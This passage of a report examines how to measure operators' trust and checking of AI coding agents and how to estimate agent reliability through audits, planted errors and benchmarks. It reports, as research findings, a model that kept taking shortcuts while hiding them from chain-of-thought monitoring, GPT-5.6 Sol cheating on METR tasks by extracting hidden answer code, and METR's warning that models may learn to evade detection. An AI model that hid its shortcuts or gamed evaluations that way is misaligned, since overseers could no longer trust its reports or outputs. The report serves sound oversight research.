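Logs from coding agents record real delegation on a much larger scale than laboratory studies can. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic's February 2026 analysis found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose over a similar range of experience. Users with around 10 sessions stopped the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is a stretch of the agent's work between messages from the user), while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

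Experienced users approve more readily and interrupt more often than new users, so reading approval as trust and interruption as distrust would make them both more and less trusting. Anthropic attributes the pattern to a change in how people supervise. A new user who dislikes a proposed command can refuse it before it runs, and so rarely has to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. Logs can therefore record the same objection as a refusal or an interruption, depending on how the person supervises.

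The explanation is plausible, but the change of method would need to have a very large effect on interruptions to account for the whole rise. For a shift from 20% to 40% automatic approval to raise interruptions from 5% to 9%, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in automatic sessions and only 1% in the others. This calculation assumes that all sessions have the same number of turns and that interruption rates depend only on the approval setting. Something else probably contributed, and Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks or have a better sense of when to step in. Comparing interruption rates for each setting on similar tasks would help to separate these possibilities.

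Selection may explain some of the rise in approval. The analysis covered people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who found the agent unreliable had probably stopped using it long before reaching that number. The average could therefore rise with experience even if many users never changed their habits. Following the same people from their first session would show how much each changed.

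The reasons for interrupting are mixed too. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user was correcting the agent or supplying technical context it lacked, and in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also stopped it because they had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed the requirements (5%). Even the largest group includes users who had forgotten to mention something, so the interruption rate is a poor measure of distrust and only a rough measure of error.

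Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A fall in interventions alone could mean that the agent had improved or that staff were paying less attention. This fall is easier to interpret because the success rate provides some evidence about results, although Claude judged whether the tasks succeeded.

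How often users approve depends on what the agent asks. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar action, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. A researcher could infer almost complete trust from the first figure and serious doubts from the second. Plans are also easier to disagree with than commands, since a user may reject a sound plan only because they prefer another.

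The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that many users click without reading, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a user who reads every request and refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%. Stronger evidence comes from a separate test in which only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work, but a decline within a session looks more like fatigue or habit than a considered change in trust.

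Many users avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions, and as of June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on several plans so that an automated check reviews actions instead of the user. It argued that this was safer than manual review, but it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. A session without manual approvals may now reflect Anthropic's choice of default rather than the user's trust, and comparing approval rates from before and after August would mostly measure the effect of that choice.

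### Delegation, expertise and finished work

More delegation can also be a sign of skill. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. One instruction from a user whom Claude rated an expert at the task led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with about 5 for a novice. Experts may trust the agent more, or they may write instructions that contain more work. Much of the difference also seems to come from which users do which tasks. After controls for the type and value of the work, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% over four steps, compared with 140% in the raw figures.

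The experts' delegation seems to have worked. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users of intermediate or higher expertise. "Verified" means that Claude judged the session successful and found hard evidence such as passing tests or saved code. But Claude rated expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went smoothly might make its user look more expert.

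*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment on the drawbacks of delegation. Twenty professionals at a large technology company worked on the same data-science problem with the same coding agent for 30 minutes while thinking aloud. The problem, taken from a real hiring test, was to predict which employees would leave. The instructions stated that the data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute for that information.

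Without intervention, the agent makes an error called label leakage. For example, it might define likely leavers as people who attend few meetings, then use the number of meetings people attend to predict who will leave. The resulting model's reported accuracy is above 90%, but only because the model reproduces the agent's definition. Of the 15 participants who got as far as training a model, 11, including four experts, submitted one with this flaw, and none of the 11 noticed it.

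Two researchers rated how involved each participant was, on a scale from an autonomous agent to full human involvement. People who delegated more finished more of the task but understood less of what they had produced (involvement had a correlation of −0.59 with completeness and 0.73 with understanding). Two designers handed in complete notebooks but could answer none of the questions about how their models worked.

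Ma and colleagues also conclude that participants who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Participants who pasted the instructions into the agent averaged 51% on validity, and those who explored the data and broke the problem down averaged 65%, but these groups had nine and five members. The difference in validity between participants with high and low understanding (62% and 51%) was not statistically significant. Participants also had different opportunities to make mistakes, because someone who never trains a model can't submit one with label leakage. The scoring left out items that did not apply, which helps, but a cautious participant who ran out of time still had fewer chances to go wrong.

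Participants' trust in the AI, which they rated beforehand, had no clear relation to the completeness or validity of their work. But more trusting participants were more confident in their output (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with the AI. The least trusting participant still delegated the implementation because they didn't know how to do it alone: "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." A log would correctly record this as reliance, but a researcher would be wrong to interpret it as trust.

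People's own reports of how much they delegate were no better a guide. Before the session, participants rated their usual way of working on the same five-point scale that the researchers later used. Novices rated themselves about one point more involved than they turned out to be, while experts were about right on average. Some of the gap may be due to the task, which was unfamiliar to many participants, but it is still a reason to be cautious about studies that only ask people how much they intend to delegate.

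The recordings also show why time spent reading is a doubtful measure of verification. One participant read the agent's work line by line, and another kept reading while admitting that they couldn't pick out problems. Both scored 38% on validity, well below average. An expert who had given the work to three subagents ran out of time before reviewing any of it. The expert's log would show no checking, but this was partly because they had misjudged how long the agents would take.

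Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses because they studied 20 people from one company, with a 30-minute limit. The findings are informative because everyone did the same task and faced the same trap. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) instead had 19 people bring tasks from their own projects and use their own coding agents, in sessions of about 40 minutes. This is closer to ordinary work, but participants' checking rates can't be compared directly because the stakes differ so much between checking figures for publication and building a game prototype.

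### What logs can show without outcomes

Even without data on outcomes, a log can show whether users' behaviour changes and under what conditions, such as whether they examine irreversible commands for longer than harmless ones or check less as a session goes on. It can also show whether they stay as involved as they say they do. Approving deletions as quickly as file reads is a warning sign, however reliable the agent is. These comparisons work best within one person and one version of the product, because workload and default settings are then less likely to differ.

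The same logs record some outcomes, such as whether tests pass and, through version control, whether someone reverts (undoes) a change. But developers also revert good code when plans change, and nobody reverts a fault they have not noticed. Anthropic's data on expertise stop at the end of the session, so they do not show whether anyone later used the code. The errors that operators find by checking are also a biased sample, since people tend to check what already looks suspicious.

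To judge whether operators check enough, researchers need to know how likely an error is, how much loss it would cause, how much time or money a check takes and what share of errors a check finds. In the example with a 3% threshold, they would need about 750 scored outputs to show that a 2% error rate is below the threshold, or about 460 to show that a 5% rate is above it. Estimating the share of errors that checks find takes more data. An estimate within 10 percentage points needs up to about 100 known errors, and finding 100 errors at a 2% error rate means scoring around 5,000 outputs.

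As with the earlier measures, the outcomes can arrive late as long as the log links each approval to the approved output. Also as before, the agent has to stay the same while the data are collected. Its interface has to stay the same too, because a new default changes how much checking the log records, even if users' trust hasn't changed.

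## Estimating reliability when correct answers are scarce or late

To judge whether operators trust, check or delegate too much, researchers need to know how often the system is right. In a laboratory they set that rate, but for a system in everyday use someone has to estimate it. Five problems can spoil the estimate: correct answers are too expensive to establish, outcomes arrive late, people check only what looks wrong, the system changes, or experts disagree about what counts as correct. More checking of the same kind makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't fix checks that are biased, out of date or disputed.

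### Answers that are expensive to check

GitHub's AI code reviewer posts no comments in 29% of its reviews. To find out how many of those silent reviews missed a serious defect, GitHub would have to pay engineers to review the code again. If the engineers check n silent reviews at random, and the true fraction that missed a serious defect is p, the chance that they find no missed defects is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if n random checks find no missed defects, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

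| Checks without a failure | Failure rate is below | Cost at 20 minutes per check |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 100 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 hours |

A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so showing a rate under 0.1% would then take about 4,700 checks. Even good systems will often have at least one failure during the checks. A reviewer that misses a serious defect in 0.05% of its silent reviews, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 checks without a failure. At a miss rate of 0.01%, the chance is 74%.

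The rule assumes that the checks are independent. Running ten tasks 300 times each gives 3,000 runs, but they provide little evidence about an eleventh task. The rule also assumes that a check always finds a failure if there is one. If engineers notice only half of the serious defects, the upper bound on the rate after 3,000 clean checks is 0.2%, not 0.1%. Planting errors can help estimate the share they notice.

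An AI grader can judge every output cheaply, but it makes mistakes too. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small human audit to correct for them. People check a random sample of the outputs that the grader has judged, and the estimate is:

error rate = share of all outputs the grader marks wrong + (share of the sample people find wrong − share of the sample the grader marks wrong)

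Suppose an agent produces 10,000 outputs and the grader marks 600 (6%) as wrong. People check 500 at random and find 25 errors. The grader missed 2 of these and marked 8 sound outputs as wrong, so it marked 31 of the 500 as wrong. The correction is (25 − 31)/500, or −1.2 percentage points, which lowers the estimated error rate from 6% to 4.8%. The 95% margin of error is about 1.3 points. The human checks alone would have given 5% with a margin of 1.9 points, and about 1,000 of them would have been needed to match the combined estimate's margin.

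The method saves work only if the grader makes fewer mistakes than the agent. In the example, the grader misjudged 10 of the 500 outputs, and the agent got 25 wrong. A grader that misjudged 25 would have saved no work, even though it would have agreed with people 95% of the time. A grader that passed every output would have had the same agreement rate, so a high rate is poor evidence that a grader works.

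The correction is valid only if the sample is random, the people checking it judge correctly, and the grader performs the same on the sample as on the other outputs. It also works badly for rare failures. If one output in 1,000 is a disaster, 500 random checks have a 61% chance of including none, and the audit then can't show whether the grader would catch one. A team that worries mainly about disasters still has to rely on something like the 3/n rule.

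### Outcomes that arrive late

Anthropic's data on novices and experts using Claude Code stop when the session ends, but a fault in the code may not cause trouble until months later. A team that estimates the error rate by dividing known faults by the agent's total output will therefore underestimate it, especially if use of the agent is growing.

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 code changes in January, 2,000 in February and 4,000 in March. Each month 5% are faulty, and each fault takes two months to be discovered. At the end of March the team knows only about January's 50 faults. Dividing these by all 7,000 changes gives an error rate of 0.7%. The correct rate of 5% comes from dividing by January's 1,000 changes. Counting only outputs old enough for their faults to have been found removes the bias, but the result describes the agent as it was in January.

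The team can get an answer sooner by using an early indicator, such as the number of changes that developers undo within a week. Suppose past records show that developers undo 40% of faulty changes in the first week and almost no sound ones. If they undo 20 of 1,000 new changes in that time, the team can estimate that about 50 (20/0.4), or 5%, are faulty.

The inference assumes that developers notice new faults as quickly as they noticed old ones. If a new model makes subtler mistakes, and developers notice only 20% of them within a week, the same 20 changes imply 100 faults. The new model would be twice as unreliable as the old one, even though the first week's count was the same. An early indicator also failed in medicine. In a trial of heart attack survivors published in 1989, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign, increased deaths.

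A safer approach is to record the early indicator for all outputs and follow a small random sample of them until their outcomes are known. The indicator can then take the grader's place in prediction-powered inference. The team can also pay experts to examine a sample thoroughly now for the faults that users would find later. This costs money but avoids the wait, which is often a good trade when the system may be out of use before the outcomes are known.

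### Checking what looks suspicious

OpenAI monitors its models when its own staff use them, and has caught some misbehaving. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, called this reassuring in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. But it warned that if future models seemed to misbehave much less, they might have learned to evade detection. A count of incidents can't show whether a model misbehaves less or hides it better, because nobody knows what the monitoring missed.

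The same thing happens on a small scale whenever operators choose what to check. For example, an operator might receive 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and check the 100 that look most suspicious.

| Outputs | Number | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious, all checked | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Not suspicious, none checked | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The log contains 30 known errors in 1,000 outputs, or 3%, while the error rate among the checked outputs is 30%. The true rate is 5%, so we would misjudge an operator's trust if we compared their beliefs with either figure. An operator who expects 3% of outputs to be wrong would seem perfectly calibrated against the log, but is slightly too trusting.

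A random audit of the other 900 outputs lets the team estimate the true error rate. If the team checks 180 of them, one in five, it can expect to find 4 errors. Each represents five errors among the 900, so the estimate for that group is 20. Adding the 30 known errors gives 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Because the audit finds so few errors, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is wide, from about 3.5% to 8%.

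In general, each checked output is weighted by one divided by its chance of selection. The suspicious outputs were certain to be checked, so each had a weight of 1, while the audited ones had a chance of 0.2 and a weight of 5. Operators can therefore keep checking whatever worries them, provided every other output has a known chance of being checked, however small. Weighting cannot correct for outputs that have no chance of being checked.

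Audits matter most when the signs that operators look for stop being reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. References to shortcuts fell by 61%, but the model did not stop taking them. According to the accompanying safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions.

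If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. A reviewer who relied on the written reasoning would have found 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126, and would have reported a 10% improvement while shortcuts increased by 26%. This was a small run that did not feed into any released model, so it doesn't show how often shortcuts go unmentioned in Google's products. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the omissions. To find unmentioned shortcuts, an auditor has to choose outputs at random and examine the work as well as the explanation.

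### What developers could tell from using AI

A randomised trial of AI coding tools gives reason to doubt that operators who have used a tool for months know how good it is without an audit. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers, who did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI.

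Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so even the end most favourable to AI was far from both the forecast and the later estimate.

When the developers used AI on a task, they could see how long it took, but they had to rely on memory or guesswork to judge how long it would have taken without it. The trial measured speed, not correctness, so it doesn't show that developers misjudge how often AI is right. Still, elapsed time is easier to notice than a hidden fault, so people who misjudge AI's effect on speed are unlikely to be reliable judges of its correctness.

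METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time the estimates leaned towards a speedup. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had been in the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less for the 47 new developers (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the estimates unreliable because the people and tasks that AI would help most were missing.

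Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they would not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. The follow-up also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which probably made refusals more common.

Suppose all of a developer's tasks would take equally long without AI, and that AI halves the time for a third of them and saves 4% on the rest. The average saving is 19%. If the developer submits only the tasks where AI saves 4%, the trial will measure 4%, however many tasks it includes. Randomising or weighting the submitted tasks doesn't help, because the missing tasks had no chance of selection. METR thinks the true speedup is likely larger than its estimates, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size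 of the change since early 2025.

Developers who used several agents at once were also hard to time, because they often worked on something else while an agent was running. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and trials that assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Each option has a drawback. For example, fixed tasks prevent developers from holding back work that suits AI, but the tasks may not resemble what developers would have chosen.

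### Systems that change

The first trial tested tools from February to June 2025. By the time METR published the follow-up in February 2026, developers were using much more capable agents. The pace of releases has since increased. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind released Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks. Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, while Argon, the first of the four, had scored 53 on 30 September, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026) reports that Neon then replaced Argon in the Gemini app, so people using the app had a different system under the same app name.

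Frequent model turnover makes it almost impossible to establish that a failure rate is very low. If a team spreads 3,000 checks evenly over four models and finds no failures, each model has only 750 checks. That puts each model's failure rate below 0.4%, whereas 3,000 checks on one model would put it below 0.1%. The 0.1% limit still applies to the average of the four, but the team can't assume it holds for the model now in use.

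A better model can also make an operator's knowledge of where the system fails less accurate. Suppose the old model fails 50 of 500 test tasks, and its successor fixes 30 of those failures but breaks 15 tasks that used to work. The failure rate falls from 10% to 7%, but 15 of the 35 failures are on tasks where the operator had learned to trust the system. An operator who checks only the tasks that the old model failed will catch 20 errors and miss 15, whereas the same checks missed none before the update.

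Running both versions on the same tasks reveals this, but comparing their average scores doesn't. A team can keep a fixed set of tasks with known answers and test each new version on it. The team has to keep the set secret, or the next model may have seen the answers in training, and has to update it as operators' work changes.

The version includes more than the model's name. On a visual-reasoning test, Neon scored 33.4% at its "high" effort setting and 28.0% at the higher "xhigh" setting, although its score of 61 on the general index came from "xhigh". An operator who changes a menu option may therefore be using a system with a different reliability. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety filters and system configurations can also change during a study. The paper draws on interviews with 16 experts who had run trials of how much AI helps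 people, and one of the proposed remedies is a versioned snapshot, a copy of the system that stays the same until the study is over.

A snapshot makes it clear which system the results describe, but the results may not apply to the next version. To reuse an estimate, a team has to assume that the new version fails on the same kinds of task at similar rates. A fixed test set can check this only for the tasks it contains. Evaluators also have little time to test each version before the next one is released. METR says that a full round of its tests takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time, a large part of the interval between Google's releases.

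### How reliability falls with task length

METR's best-known measurements show why a single success rate is not enough, even when the system stays the same. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works.

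The curve has roughly this form, where t is the human time and h is the 50% horizon:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

A larger β means a steeper fall. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's 50% horizon for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. Those two points give a β of about 0.81, from which the other rates in the table follow.

| Time a person needs | GPT-5's predicted success rate |
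|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

As with easy and hard questions, the overall success rate depends on the mix of short and long tasks. GPT-5 would succeed at about 80% of a workload of 80 five-minute tasks and 20 eight-hour tasks, but only 60% if the two kinds were equally common.

Task length alone doesn't determine whether an agent will succeed. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps mainly on the tasks with mixed results.

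Operators who delegate important work would like to know the 99% horizon. The curve puts it at about 30 seconds for GPT-5, but METR doesn't report such figures, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would distort the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible model. It found that tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took 2 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rose much as METR assumes. The decline at the top of the table is therefore probably less smooth than it appears.

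*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's latest measurements, which add much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's headline figure is normally the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. If a model's 50% horizon is 40 hours and its success rate falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon is only about 7 hours. A manager who hears that AI can do a week's work and gives it a week-long task should then expect it to fail about half the time.

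The length of the time horizons is much less certain than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats the human times, which often rest on a few attempts or an expert's guess, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. METR (2026), in a March analysis of its own assumptions, thought that correcting for noise in the human times might instead lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, and could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. The growth rate is enough for forecasting AI progress, but an operator deciding whether to hand over a task today needs to know the current horizon.

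The definition of success can matter even more. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR scores the cheating runs | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
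| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. One problem was a shortage of long tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, counted only five tasks of 16 hours or more among the 228 in the version of the test that METR used at the time. For an operator, the usual rule makes sense, because code that passes a test by copying the answer won't work on a problem with no written answer. But the rule depends on catching the cheating. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate. METR's reviewers check the runs that software or a person has flagged, so the selective-checking problem applies here too. A random audit of the unflagged runs would show how much cheating the reviewers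 miss.

Even a perfectly scored benchmark gives the reliability of its own tasks. METR's are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and the people who set the times had little background knowledge of the project, much like a new contractor. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, for reasons such as poor quality and broken conventions. If an agent passes 80% of the tests and maintainers reject half of what passes, only 40% of its work is usable. (Maintainers turn down some human work too, so the missing 40 points are not all due to the AI.)

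An organisation can better estimate an agent's reliability on its own work by building a benchmark from past tasks, giving the agent the tools and background information its operators would provide, and having its own reviewers judge the results. The estimate applies to future work only as long as that work resembles the past tasks. Operators soon give a good agent harder jobs, so the benchmark has to get harder as well.

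### Tasks without an agreed answer

Some of the open-ended tasks in METR's November update have no answer key. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new tests of AI ability. METR's researchers scored the tests and considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

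These results are a reason not to use success on checkable tasks to predict success elsewhere. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can verify success. Models therefore get the most effective training on the tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark. An operator who uses a model's coding record to predict its judgement about research will probably trust that judgement too much.

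Without an answer key, researchers usually ask experts to judge the AI's work. Suppose two experts review 100 research plans written by an AI. One considers 60 good enough to use, the other considers 50 good enough, and 45 plans are on both lists. The AI's success rate is 45% if a plan needs both experts' approval and 65% (60 + 50 − 45) if it needs only one. Reviewing 1,000 plans would make both figures more precise but wouldn't remove the 20-point gap, because the gap comes from the experts' disagreement.

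An AI grader doesn't remove the experts' disagreement either. A team will get an estimate near 60% if it trains or corrects the grader on the first expert's verdicts, and near 50% if it uses the second expert's. Prediction-powered inference would put a narrow margin of error around either figure, which could make the grading standard look settled even though the experts dispute it.

Some disagreements disappear when the experts discuss them or answer a more precise question. For example, "Would this experiment tell the two explanations apart?" may have a correct answer, and it leaves less room for differences of taste than "Is this a good plan?" It also helps to mix in plans written by people and hide who wrote each one. If the experts approve of only half of the human plans, approving of half of the AI's is no reason to trust it less than a colleague.

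If experts still disagree about how many of the plans are usable, the benchmark should be a range. When one expert says 45% and another says 65%, an operator who expects 55% can't be called too trusting or too distrustful, but one who expects 90% trusts the AI too much by either expert's standard.

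## Tests with planted errors and randomised advice

When correct answers are scarce, late or disputed, an experimenter can sometimes create a reference point. They can plant a known error in the work and see whether the operator catches it. Where no option is wrong, they can randomise the AI's recommendations and measure how closely people's decisions follow them.

### Fictional bombs in real baggage

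Airports have planted errors for more than 20 years. Threat image projection (TIP) is X-ray machine software that occasionally inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners do not know which bags contain one. If they report the threat, they see a message that it was fictional. They also see a message if they miss it or take too long. The machine builds up a detection rate for each screener from these results, although most screeners will never see a real bomb. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, a supplier's page, describes TIP as a regulated part of cabin baggage screening in the UK.

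The method soon spread to people who supervise automation. Maguire and Dunn evaluated TIP for the US Federal Aviation Administration on the CTX 5000, a checked-baggage scanner that detects explosives automatically. Its operators supervised the scanner much as a developer reviews a coding agent's work.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues distinguish the reliability of the scores from their validity. Reliability here means that a screener would get a similar score if tested again. Two screeners who detect 14 and 17 of 20 images may be equally good, so a reliable score takes a lot of data, and airports have to pool each screener's results over a long period. Validity means that the score reflects how well the screener would detect real threats, which more data cannot guarantee.

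The fictional items can look fake, which threatens the test's validity. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* lists several giveaways, including threats that seem to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at a 45-degree angle in a neatly packed bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that such images may undermine the method. A screener who learns to spot bad editing will get a high score without being any better at finding bombs.

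A detection rate also has to be reported with a false alarm rate, because someone who flagged every bag would catch every planted threat.

### Estimating how many errors remain

Software engineers have also used planted errors to estimate how many natural errors a program still contains, a method called fault seeding. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, credit the method to Mills and work out its confidence limits. The logic comes from ecologists, who estimate fish populations by tagging some fish, returning them to the lake and seeing what share of the next catch has tags.

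Suppose someone plants 20 errors in an AI's output. An operator catches 14 of them and also finds 7 natural errors. The operator's catch rate for planted errors is 14/20, or 70%. If natural errors are equally easy to find, the 7 are 70% of the total:

natural errors = 7 / 0.7 = 10

The operator has therefore missed about 3 natural errors. This estimate is rough even if the assumption holds. The 95% confidence interval for the total number of natural errors runs from 7 to 20, so the operator could have missed anywhere from none to 13.

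The estimate also depends on the assumption that the operator catches natural errors at the same rate as planted ones. If the rates differ, the same 7 finds imply a different total.

| Operator's catch rate for natural errors | Natural errors in all | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 1 |
| 70% | 10 | 3 |
| 50% | 14 | 7 |
| 35% | 20 | 13 |

Planted errors are probably easier to find than real ones in most cases, because people plant mistakes they can think of, while the errors that survive a long review are those nobody thought of. Planting can also leave traces, as it does in X-ray images. If someone changes one figure in a finished report, the later calculations still use the old figure, and a careful reader may notice the contradiction. An agent that made the error itself would have carried the wrong figure through the whole report. Reusing mistakes that similar models have made gives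 more natural errors, but only of the kinds that someone has already found.

A second operator can help to test the assumption. *Estimating the Number of Faults* (Lloyd, Yip and Chan, 1999) compared seeding with other designs, including one in which testers mark each natural fault they detect and see whether they detect it again. Suppose a second operator works without seeing the first one's findings and finds 8 natural errors, including 4 of the 7 that the first operator found. The second operator has caught 4/7 of the first operator's natural errors, so the total is about 8 / (4/7), or 14. This differs from the estimate of 10 from planted errors, but with so few errors the difference could be due to chance.

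Two operators will both tend to find the obvious errors, which makes their lists overlap more and the estimated total too low. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) therefore recommends a model that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Such models provide little information about errors that practically no one can see, because those errors don't appear on anyone's list.

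### Rare errors and expected tests

Planting errors makes operators encounter them more often. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, largely because they become less ready to report one. If 1,000 outputs contain 10 natural errors, planting another 20 raises the error rate from 1% to 3%. An operator who catches 70% of errors at the 3% rate may catch a much smaller share at 1%. Airport security benefits from this effect because the extra targets and the feedback keep screeners alert, but it biases measurement unless the organisation intends to keep planting errors at the same rate indefinitely.

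Planting fewer errors reduces the bias but makes the test take much longer. With one planted error per 1,000 outputs, an operator who reviews 50 outputs a day sees one every 20 working days. Collecting 20 results from that operator would take 400 working days, and the developer would have replaced the model several times by then.

Planted errors can also distort the trust the researcher wants to measure. An operator who sees 3% of outputs go wrong has reason to trust the system less than one who sees 1%. A message after each test, as in TIP, lets operators ignore planted errors when they judge the system. But it also reminds them that someone is testing them, and they may check more carefully than usual. If operators know about the tests but never learn which errors were planted, they may dismiss a real problem as another test.

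In an airport, a missed test does no harm because the bomb exists only on the screen. A fault planted in software is real until someone removes it, and an agent may build more code on top of it in the meantime. If a team plants 20 faults a week and removes 99% of them, about 10 of the 1,040 planted in a year will reach users. Safer designs stop the work immediately after the operator's decision, or use a copy that nobody depends on. The test in which paid testers saw dangerous commands in Claude Code used such a copy, with the drawback that the testers had no code of their own to protect.

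An operator who misses an error might not have looked, might have looked without seeing it, or might have seen something odd and believed the system anyway. Only the last is clearly about trust, and the miss alone does not show which happened. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, used a randomised label to separate trust from skill. Education experts reviewed student work with a deliberately wrong score, attributed to either a person or an AI. The work and the error were identical, so a reliable difference in how experts corrected the score under the two labels would have to come from what they thought of the source.

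### Anthropic's coin-flip trial

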